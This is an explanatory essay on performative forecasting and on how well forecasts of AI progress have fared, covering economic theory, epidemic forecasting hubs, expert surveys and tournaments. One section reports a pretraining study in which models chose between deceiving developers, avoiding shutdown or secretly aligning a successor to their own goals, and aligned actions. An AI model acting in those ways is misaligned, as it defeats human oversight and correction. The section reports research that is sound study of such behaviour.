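The people who fund, build and regulate AI can read forecasts of its progress and act on them, which may change the date or pace of that progress. Researchers call this effect of a forecast on its own target performativity. A forecast can help bring about what it predicts, as when a rumour of a bank's collapse leads savers to withdraw their money, or help prevent it, as when a traffic warning leads drivers to take another road. In both cases, the third condition in the argument about the weather, that the target does not respond to the forecast, fails.

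### Morgenstern's objection

In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service sold business forecasts based on curves for speculation, business and money, which seemed to rise and fall in a regular order. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped found game theory, used a stay at Harvard to write a book, published in 1928, that rejected such forecasting altogether.

Robert Leonard's history of game theory, excerpted in *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), reports that Morgenstern considered economic samples too small and too mixed for statistics, and thought economists could find only loose laws. His other objection to economic forecasting would apply even to a forecaster with perfect data. A widely accepted forecast, he wrote, "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". For example, if an institute predicts that the price of wheat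 will fall next year, farmers who believe it might plant less, so the harvest shrinks and the price rises instead.

Morgenstern compared this problem to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty, as *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019) recounts. Holmes takes a train towards Dover, and Moriarty follows. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier station. If Moriarty expects that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the problem was much worse in an economy, where many people try to outguess one another at once.

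He contrasted the economist with the astronomer, whose predictions can't move the stars. Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, extended the point to all of nature in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. They were very nearly right about the weather. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on performativity and lists weather prediction among the uses where feedback is less common.

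Weather forecasts have only small effects on the weather itself. Crews use them to choose clouds to seed with silver iodide, which is meant to draw out extra rain or snow. On the evening of the 2008 Beijing Olympics opening ceremony, officials fired more than a thousand rockets into approaching clouds to keep the stadium dry. It stayed dry, but nobody can show that it would have rained otherwise. Perdomo (2025) notes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that climate forecasts can also affect later weather through policy. But the world is warming by only about 0.02 °C a year, so even stopping the warming tomorrow would make no visible difference to a ten-day forecast.

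### The reply of 1954

In two 1954 replies to Morgenstern, economists Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon asked whether a forecaster can publish a prediction, change events by doing so, and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog.

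Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, give a short version of the argument. The outcome depends on the published forecast through a response function:

outcome = R(forecast)

Suppose that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and that R, which gives the outcome for each published forecast, is continuous, so it has no jumps. At a forecast of 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast. At a forecast of 1, it can't be higher. The outcome must therefore equal the forecast for at least one number from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who publishes that number will be right.

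Take an invented town where 60% of people would catch flu this winter if nobody published a forecast. People who read an alarming forecast take more care, so that

outcome = 0.6 − 0.5 × forecast

A forecaster who publishes 0.6 will be wrong, because only 0.3 of the town falls ill. The same forecast would have been right if the forecaster had kept it private. To find the public forecast that comes true, set the outcome equal to the forecast:

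forecast = 0.6 − 0.5 × forecast

1.5 × forecast = 0.6

forecast = 0.4

A forecast can still be right when people react to it, provided the forecaster allows for their reactions. For example, if the forecaster publishes that 40% of the town will fall ill, then 40% does. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is getting the private prediction right.

The proof shows only that such a forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find it, the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half of the town believes it, the response becomes 0.6 − 0.25 × forecast, and the forecast that comes true is 0.48. If the forecaster publishes 0.4 instead, half of the town will fall ill. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic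 events*, also found in a model of markets under uncertainty that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

The response to a forecast may also change abruptly, because many official decisions depend on thresholds. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the COVID-19 pandemic. A government orders social distancing whenever forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. Every probability a forecaster could publish is then wrong, since an outbreak never follows a forecast of 80% and always follows a forecast of 30%.

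Perdomo proved that forecasters can still meet a weaker standard in such cases if they choose among forecasts at random. In the distancing example, a forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%. An outbreak follows every forecast of 49.9% and no forecast of 50.1%. If a reader rounds both numbers to 50%, the forecasts are calibrated, because outbreaks follow about half of them. But the rounded forecasts don't help the reader tell a dangerous month from a safe one.

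### Finding the right forecast by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know the response function can publish a forecast, observe the outcome, and publish that outcome as the next forecast. The table shows the results for the first town and for one with more anxious residents, where the outcome is 1 − 1.5 × forecast but can't fall below zero. The self-consistent forecast is 40% in both towns.

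| Round | First town: forecast | First town: outcome | Anxious town: forecast | Anxious town: outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 41.3% | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 39.4% | 90.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 40.3% | 0% | 100% |

In the first town, the forecast's distance from 40% halves every round. In the anxious town, it grows by half every round until the forecasts swing between 0% and 100% indefinitely.

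Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved a general version of this for machine-learning models. Developers often retrain a model on new data, and the previous version may have influenced those data. A bank's model, for example, can raise the interest rate of a risky borrower and so make a default more likely. Retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

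ε is how far the data can shift when the model's settings change by one unit. γ is the smallest curvature of the model's loss, which measures how firmly a given set of data determines the best settings. β is the most the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change by one unit. The data must respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how firmly they determine its settings. For a single number scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition is that the outcome moves by less than the forecast does. ε is 0.5 in the first town and 1.5 in the anxious one. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge when ε reaches the limit.

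A forecaster can do better in the anxious town by moving only halfway from the old forecast to the latest outcome. Starting from 50%, the next forecasts are 37.5%, 40.6% and 39.8%. A more recent result by Farina and Perdomo drops the limit on ε. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises their result as showing that if developers use a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a random choice among the models they have published is stable, however the data respond.

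In the basic theory, a forecast has the same effect each time it is published, but people may not behave that way. A town that has had two false alarms will probably believe the next warning less, so the relation the forecaster is trying to learn changes, as in the Lucas critique. Forecasting a target that responds to forecasts is therefore harder but still possible, as long as the response follows a constant rule and the forecaster has enough rounds to learn it. Flu forecasters get a new round every winter, while someone predicting when AI will first do some kind of work gets only one outcome.

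### Correct forecasts that are useless or harmful

In the first town, 40% of people fall ill after the correct forecast of 40%, but only 30% fall ill after the incorrect forecast of 60%. A health official might well prefer the incorrect forecast, at least until people noticed the exaggeration. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a forecaster can get a good score by learning, which means fitting the forecast to the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world to a state where the forecast scores well.

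Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposite cases from medicine. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may stop life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then counts as a correct prediction. If another model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it, and the model appears to have been wrong. A comparison of past accuracy would favour the first model, even though the second did more good.

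A forecast that comes true can even have the worst accuracy of all. Suppose the chance of a run on a bank depends on the published forecast like this:

chance of a run = 0.5 + 0.9 × (forecast − 0.5)

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.12 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The only forecast that matches the run probability it produces is 50%, and it has the largest error in the table. Repeated republishing leads to it because the response of 0.9 is below the limit of 1. The forecaster then sees runs half of the time, as predicted, and has no evidence of a problem. John Miller and colleagues proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that republishing can lead to the forecast with the largest error when the response is between half the limit and the limit. Forecasts of certain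 calm and certain panic also get equally good scores, though savers would prefer calm.

When a forecast can influence the event, forecasters can have a reason to exaggerate. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the squared error used here, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that this guarantee fails once forecasts influence events. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and publishing a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast. An honest forecast of 70% has an average squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 80% raises the chance to 72.5% and has an average error of 0.205, so the forecaster gets a better score by overstating the chance.

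### Forecasts that state the response

A forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. In the distancing example, a forecaster can say that there will be no large outbreak if the government orders distancing, and that there will be one if it doesn't. Both statements are correct and remain so after they are published. Boeken and colleagues call a target of this kind forecast-invariant. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, similarly projects temperatures for several possible paths of emissions.

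The method depends on choosing the right conditions. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the stated response, and nothing else may influence both the response and the outcome. If a frightening forecast also persuades people to stay at home without an order, the prediction for the case without an order becomes wrong. The forecaster would then have to include voluntary caution among the conditions.

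Scoring is also harder, because the scorer sees what happens under only one of the possible responses. Suppose an outbreak has a 50% chance without distancing and no chance with it. If a forecaster honestly reports both probabilities, the government may take the risk of not distancing, and the forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.25. If the forecaster instead says 95% for the case without distancing, the government distances. The scorer can then check only the forecast for distancing, which correctly said no outbreak, and gives a perfect score. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules fail in general even for forecast-invariant targets. They propose either tying the forecaster's reward to the decision-maker's interests or using a score built on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities.

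### What happened to epidemic forecasts

In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public changed their behaviour. A week later the government ordered a lockdown. The official count was about 40,000 by the summer, but this did not show that the forecast had failed, as critics claimed, because the condition it depended on never held. The report probably influenced the decision to lock down, but ministers were also watching hospitals fill up in Italy and London, so nobody can say how much the forecast contributed.

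Other forecasters stayed with short ranges, where reactions have little time to take effect. From 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of groups and combined them into an ensemble. Estee Cramer and colleagues scored the hub's forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble's forecasts were the most consistently accurate, and about two-thirds of the 27 individual models beat a persistence forecast based on the latest weekly figure. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

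Forecasts of cases did worse. Velma Lopez and colleagues examined about 9.7 million of the hub's case forecasts from 24 teams. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. At a similar European hub, the ensemble's accuracy held steady over four weeks for deaths but declined for cases. The delay between infection and death is a likely reason. Most people who will die in the next two or three weeks are already infected, so neither a forecast nor a new policy can change that number much, but either can affect new infections within days. These scores aren't proof that forecasts altered the outcomes, because new variants and changes in testing also affected the case numbers.

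A separate US project, the Scenario Modeling Hub, made conditional forecasts covering several months. Its organisers fixed assumptions about vaccination, control measures and similar factors, and teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under each set. Emily Howerton and colleagues found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, the combined projections were about as reliable as their stated ranges implied. Stating the policy response in each scenario solved the problem of performativity, but it couldn't account for a variant that no scenario included.

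### Have forecasts changed the development of AI?

A scaling law forecasts the loss a model will reach if it is trained with a given amount of compute, and publishing the law doesn't change that relation. But publication can change when somebody uses that much compute, because the date depends on spending and a forecast can persuade people to spend. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI cited the smooth fall in loss with scale as part of its reason for training a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 had. The company's own account links a forecast to a decision, though OpenAI had made the forecast itself and may have wanted a larger model anyway.

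The chip industry has a longer record of forecasts influencing their own outcomes. From the early 1990s until 2016, semiconductor companies published roadmaps describing what each new generation of chips would require and when. Equipment makers have to start work years ahead, so shared dates helped them to be ready at the same time. Gordon Moore described his law as largely self-fulfilling, because companies believed that any firm that fell behind that pace would lose its market. In the late 1990s, companies got ahead of the roadmap, moving from a new generation every three years to one every two.

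Even so, the roadmaps don't fully explain the steady progress. Many of the technologies that Farmer and Lafond examined improved along regular trends without any comparable plan. Setting a target also doesn't guarantee the result. Intel planned its 10-nanometre chips for about 2016 and didn't ship them in large numbers until 2019. The roadmap probably kept the industry closer to the trend while the engineering problems were solvable.

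Some investors have acted on AI forecasts. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He then started an investment fund based on the same thesis, and a year later it reportedly held more than $1.5 billion. But a fund that mostly buys existing shares in chip and power companies adds little to the compute that developers have. The large technology companies, which were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, had their own sales figures to guide them.

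The evidence on policy is weaker. In a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*. He said he didn't know whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, because China might not stop. There's no public evidence that the scenario changed a decision. *AI 2027* leaves the response open, with two endings that depend on whether the leaders of a fictional company race ahead or slow down.

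Warnings have also failed to produce the intended response. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no major laboratory announced a pause in response. If companies do slow down after the 2026 calls to pace development, they may be reacting to forecasts, but also to accidents, government pressure or problems with their own systems.

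Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Palacio-Vera's model contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. An AI company that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is a tracker. A government that restricts AI because it expects companies to race acts more like a hermit. In the model, a group with many hermits settles at a stable point, where forecasters who could make a correct prediction in private can also publish one. In a group made up almost entirely of trackers, a forecast that everybody believes can make itself come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. Nobody has measured which group the AI industry and its regulators more closely resemble.

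Measuring how much forecasts affect AI development would be hard because forecasts and decisions respond to the same news. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many forecasters moved up their predicted dates for advanced AI, and investors put more money into AI. These changes would have happened together even if no investor had read a forecast. A researcher could show forecasts to a random half of a group of investors or officials and compare their choices with those of the other half, but couldn't run that experiment on a whole industry.

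### Models that learn from text about AI

Researchers can run that kind of experiment on AI models, because they can train several copies on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave the way their training text describes AI behaving. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got text filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

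The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios from texts on AI safety. One was based on a passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI works on its successor. The model had to choose between making the successor loyal to the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

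| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and their effect carried over to new scenarios. The bad examples raised misaligned choices by six points on the scenarios they covered and not at all on the rest. The team then gave all four models the same further training, which turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples still made misaligned choices only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because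 frequent bad behaviour in early training is easier to correct later.

So the experiment shows that text about AI affects the models trained on it, at least for small models answering multiple-choice questions. It's weaker evidence that gloomy forecasts produce dangerous systems. The added documents made up billions of tokens, far more than any single forecast, and they described how AI systems act rather than when they will arrive. The fall from 45% to 31% when the team removed text about AI suggests that existing writing does some harm. But the filter also removed science fiction and everything else that mentioned AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, so we can't tell from this result how much forecasts contributed.

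### Forecasts that assume nobody intervenes

Some AI forecasters already state a condition about how people will respond. In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption and to estimate when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers could carry out training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 if they were willing to pay for them.

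These conditions protect a forecast from some of the effects of publishing it. If governments halted large training runs in 2030, the survey's forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 would not have been wrong. But the wording leaves out most of the responses that matter. A law requiring a licence for large training runs might or might not count as a major disruption, and a surge of investment prompted by the forecasts would not. A more useful forecast would give separate dates for each combination of policy and spending, much as climate scientists make separate projections for different levels of emissions. Only one combination would happen, so most of those dates could never be scored.

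## Is skill at forecasting AI improving?

Weather forecasters improve by checking their forecasts, and AI forecasters get far fewer chances to do that. A weather centre that issues a ten-day forecast daily collects 3,650 scores a year for each quantity it predicts, each averaged over a hemisphere. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI and pandemics. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. Its main findings on AI come from four of those 38, and the next answers are due in 2030. A question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can, will arrive can only be answered once.

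Slow feedback can also make the worse forecaster look better. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who says 2%, and there is a two-thirds chance that it won't happen in the first twenty years.

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked sooner, but a benchmark stops being useful once AI systems get nearly everything right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In 2025 he predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI systems reached 94% by September 2026, so there is almost nothing left to forecast for 2030. Meteorologists could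 keep scoring the same quantity at seven and ten days when three-day forecasts became nearly perfect, but AI forecasters have to switch to a new test, which has no past record.

Hindcasts are also less useful for AI than for weather. A weather program can forecast January 1949 without using any knowledge of how that month turned out, but a person who tries to forecast 2025 using only what was known in 2022 already knows about ChatGPT. AI systems have the same problem if their training text describes the outcome, and telling them to ignore it doesn't work well. A fixed rule, such as Farmer and Lafond's for technology prices, avoids this because it uses only the numbers it is given. But someone still has to choose which series to extend, and anyone choosing in 2026 already knew that programming and mathematics were the important ones.

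### Four surveys of AI researchers

In the third of AI Impacts' four surveys, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in 2023 were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the rounds are unusually easy to compare. The table shows how that date has moved, along with the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated.

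| Survey | Responses | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey of AI researchers in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial site Portfolio, reports that about 10% of the invited researchers replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its sample from.

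The two date columns describe nearly the same event, but their dates are 56 years apart even in the latest round. The choice of question therefore changes the date more than eight years of AI progress did. The dates also depend on the analysts, because each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts must choose how to fit a curve to each researcher's pairs and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*).

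Nobody can score these dates yet, but their movement is a weak test of forecasting skill. If forecasters use all the available information, a forecast should be as likely to move later as earlier. The date for every task moved earlier all three times, which has a one in eight chance if each direction is equally likely.

On the forecasting website Metaculus, where users' scores depend on their accuracy, the median forecast for the first general AI system was about 2040 in late November 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2023 it was in the early 2030s, and it has barely changed in the three years since; in July 2026 it was October 2032. This stability is consistent with a good forecast, but also with a group having settled on a number.

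### How the dated milestones turned out

The surveys also asked about specific achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander graded 32 of these in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that the 2016 group had predicted six of them too early and six too late, and that only one result fell outside the group's 90% ranges. Researchers had been 90% sure that AI would have mastered the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

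The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones had come earlier than its median dates, eight of them outside its 90% ranges. Some had already happened when the survey took place. For example, the group predicted that an AI would beat poker champions in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and reached five more milestones, which the group had expected to take between four and ten years.

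Alexander suggests that the 2016 group was partly lucky. Researchers may say "about six years" for anything that sounds moderately hard, whatever the current year is. If they say this in 2016 and again in 2022, and the milestone comes in 2023, the first forecast looks nearly right and the second about five years too late. The evidence half supports this. Over six years, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had kept predicting the same date, and it would have moved six years if they had always predicted the same number of years ahead.

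The grading was also harsher on the 2022 group than on the 2016 group. The 2022 group's earliest median date was 2024, so grading in 2023 could show that its dates were too late but not that they were too early. Even so, its misses outside the 90% ranges are bad. The 2022 group did better on one of the hardest milestones, proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. It predicted 2037, while the 2016 group predicted 2066. According to Todd, AI systems had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If those results hold up, the 2016 group's date was 40 years too late and the 2022 group's was 11 years too late.

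Todd reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet validated the proof. If the proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

### A tournament, a panel and a yearly survey

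The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together experts on each subject and superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with exceptional records at predicting world events. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
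| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend. The tournament therefore showed no forecast skill relative to the trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

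The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that regularly answers new questions. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked the panel to forecast AI's best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% only by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

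That was a clear miss, but on a very small test. A reader of the Institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points and the median forecast amounted to two correct answers. At the time, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%, or eight problems.

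Another group of forecasters did better on benchmarks. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its strong reasoning model o3 during that time. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so one year of results couldn't show whose long-range view was better.

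The AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Todd reports that the project found events had moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, so a year in the scenario has taken 13 to 17 months. He considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. *AI 2027* was meant to show the single most likely course of events, and many of its authors expected the median course to be slower.

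### Which way the errors lean

Most of the recent forecasts that were wrong about AI underestimated the speed of progress, unlike two forecasts about climate technology from the 2022 tournament. The table compares them, with revenue given as a yearly rate.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
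| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, 2024 (superforecasters) | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
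| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 (superforecasters) | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Scoring forecasts before their deadline exaggerates this pattern. A forecast for the end of 2026 that is too slow can be proven wrong in April, but one that is too fast can't be proven wrong until the year is over. The errors found by October will therefore mostly be forecasts that were too slow. This can't explain the tournament's benchmark results, because those questions were about scores on a fixed date.

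Who makes the forecast also matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, yet the surveyed researchers were mostly too cautious. Public figures have erred the other way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the boldest public predictions, and by September 2026 only one of the five with a final grade had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including a prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site is anonymous and selects predictions for being loud, so these results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen.

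Forecasters have been better at predicting that AI's wider effects would be slow. Todd and most others expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

### Have later forecasts been better?

Experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks. Respondents to the late 2024 survey were about right, and the expert panel of late 2025 underestimated progress again. These results don't show a trend, and the three exercises differ in almost every way that matters. The tournament's forecasts were for two or three years ahead, and the others were for about one. The 2024 respondents were also unusual. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people who expected advanced AI fairly soon and thought an AI catastrophe likely.

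Even with the same people and horizon, a few dozen questions can't show much, because their errors share a cause. If language models improve faster than expected, forecasts for mathematics, programming and reading will all be too low together. For n questions whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives

effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The 2024 survey had eleven questions. If the correlation between questions were 0.5, which is a guess, they would give as much information as 11 ÷ 6, or about 1.8, independent questions. A thousand questions about the same year would give as much as about two. Telling whether forecasters are improving therefore takes more years of forecasts, and nobody has kept scores on a stable set of AI questions for more than a few years.

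A better way to measure whether AI is harder to forecast than other subjects is to compare forecasts with a simple formula that uses only how often similar events happened before. Alexander cites such a comparison for Metaculus forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions. Metaculus beat the formula by an average of 1.25 points across all questions but only 0.88 on the 56 about AI, so its AI forecasts had skill, though less than usual. The AI questions may have been harder, or Metaculus users may know less about AI than about politics.

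Individual forecasters do report learning. Todd says he corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards. He had set his forecasts halfway between the old pace of progress and the faster one that began in 2024, because he wasn't sure the faster one would last. He had also thought of benchmark scores in percentage points, but scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, in which the odds of a correct answer grow by a steady factor. If a model scores 5% and its odds double every quarter, it scores 9.5% after one quarter and 46% after a year. Adding 4.5 points each quarter would give only 23% after a year. A forecaster can correct this mistake permanently, although Todd's evidence is his own account of a few questions.

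### Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction from AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of many claims about AI, think no amount of practice will improve some forecasts. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a probability is induction from a reference class, a set of similar past events, which requires that the laws governing those events stay constant. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. Another way is deduction from a theory of how the event comes about, which requires knowing the laws involved. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have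 counted thousands of small impacts and can calculate how frequency falls with size. No such theory exists for AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider estimates based on the brain's computing power far weaker than the asteroid estimates.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which needs a good record to support it. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. An expert near the top of the first group gave an estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster near the bottom of the second. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't show who is right. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would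 take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score.

That number depends heavily on the setup. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and the same calculation gives roughly 100,000. If all the events have true probabilities below 1%, it gives about a thousand. So a tournament of rare events could catch a forecaster who exaggerates small risks, but the events would have to be unlike extinction, and the objection about reference classes would still apply.

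In a published reply, a member of Metaculus's staff argued that people make claims about unprecedented events anyway, and that a number is clearer than a word like "negligible". Giving probabilities also makes clear what would change someone's mind. Suppose one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%, and AI then helps shut down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had thought this very unlikely, might raise their estimate a thousandfold, while the second would hardly change theirs. Metaculus has also forecast events with few precedents. Its users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, when some commentators were still ruling it out. Russia invaded on 24 February.

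Her last argument is that people whose short-range forecasts about AI keep failing deserve less trust about the long run. The tournament offers a test of this. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions and their views on long-term risks, so the scores so far don't favour either the worried or the unworried. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about extinction forecasts, but their argument doesn't apply to forecasts of revenue or test scores, which can be extrapolated from past data and checked within a year.

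### What can improve without equations

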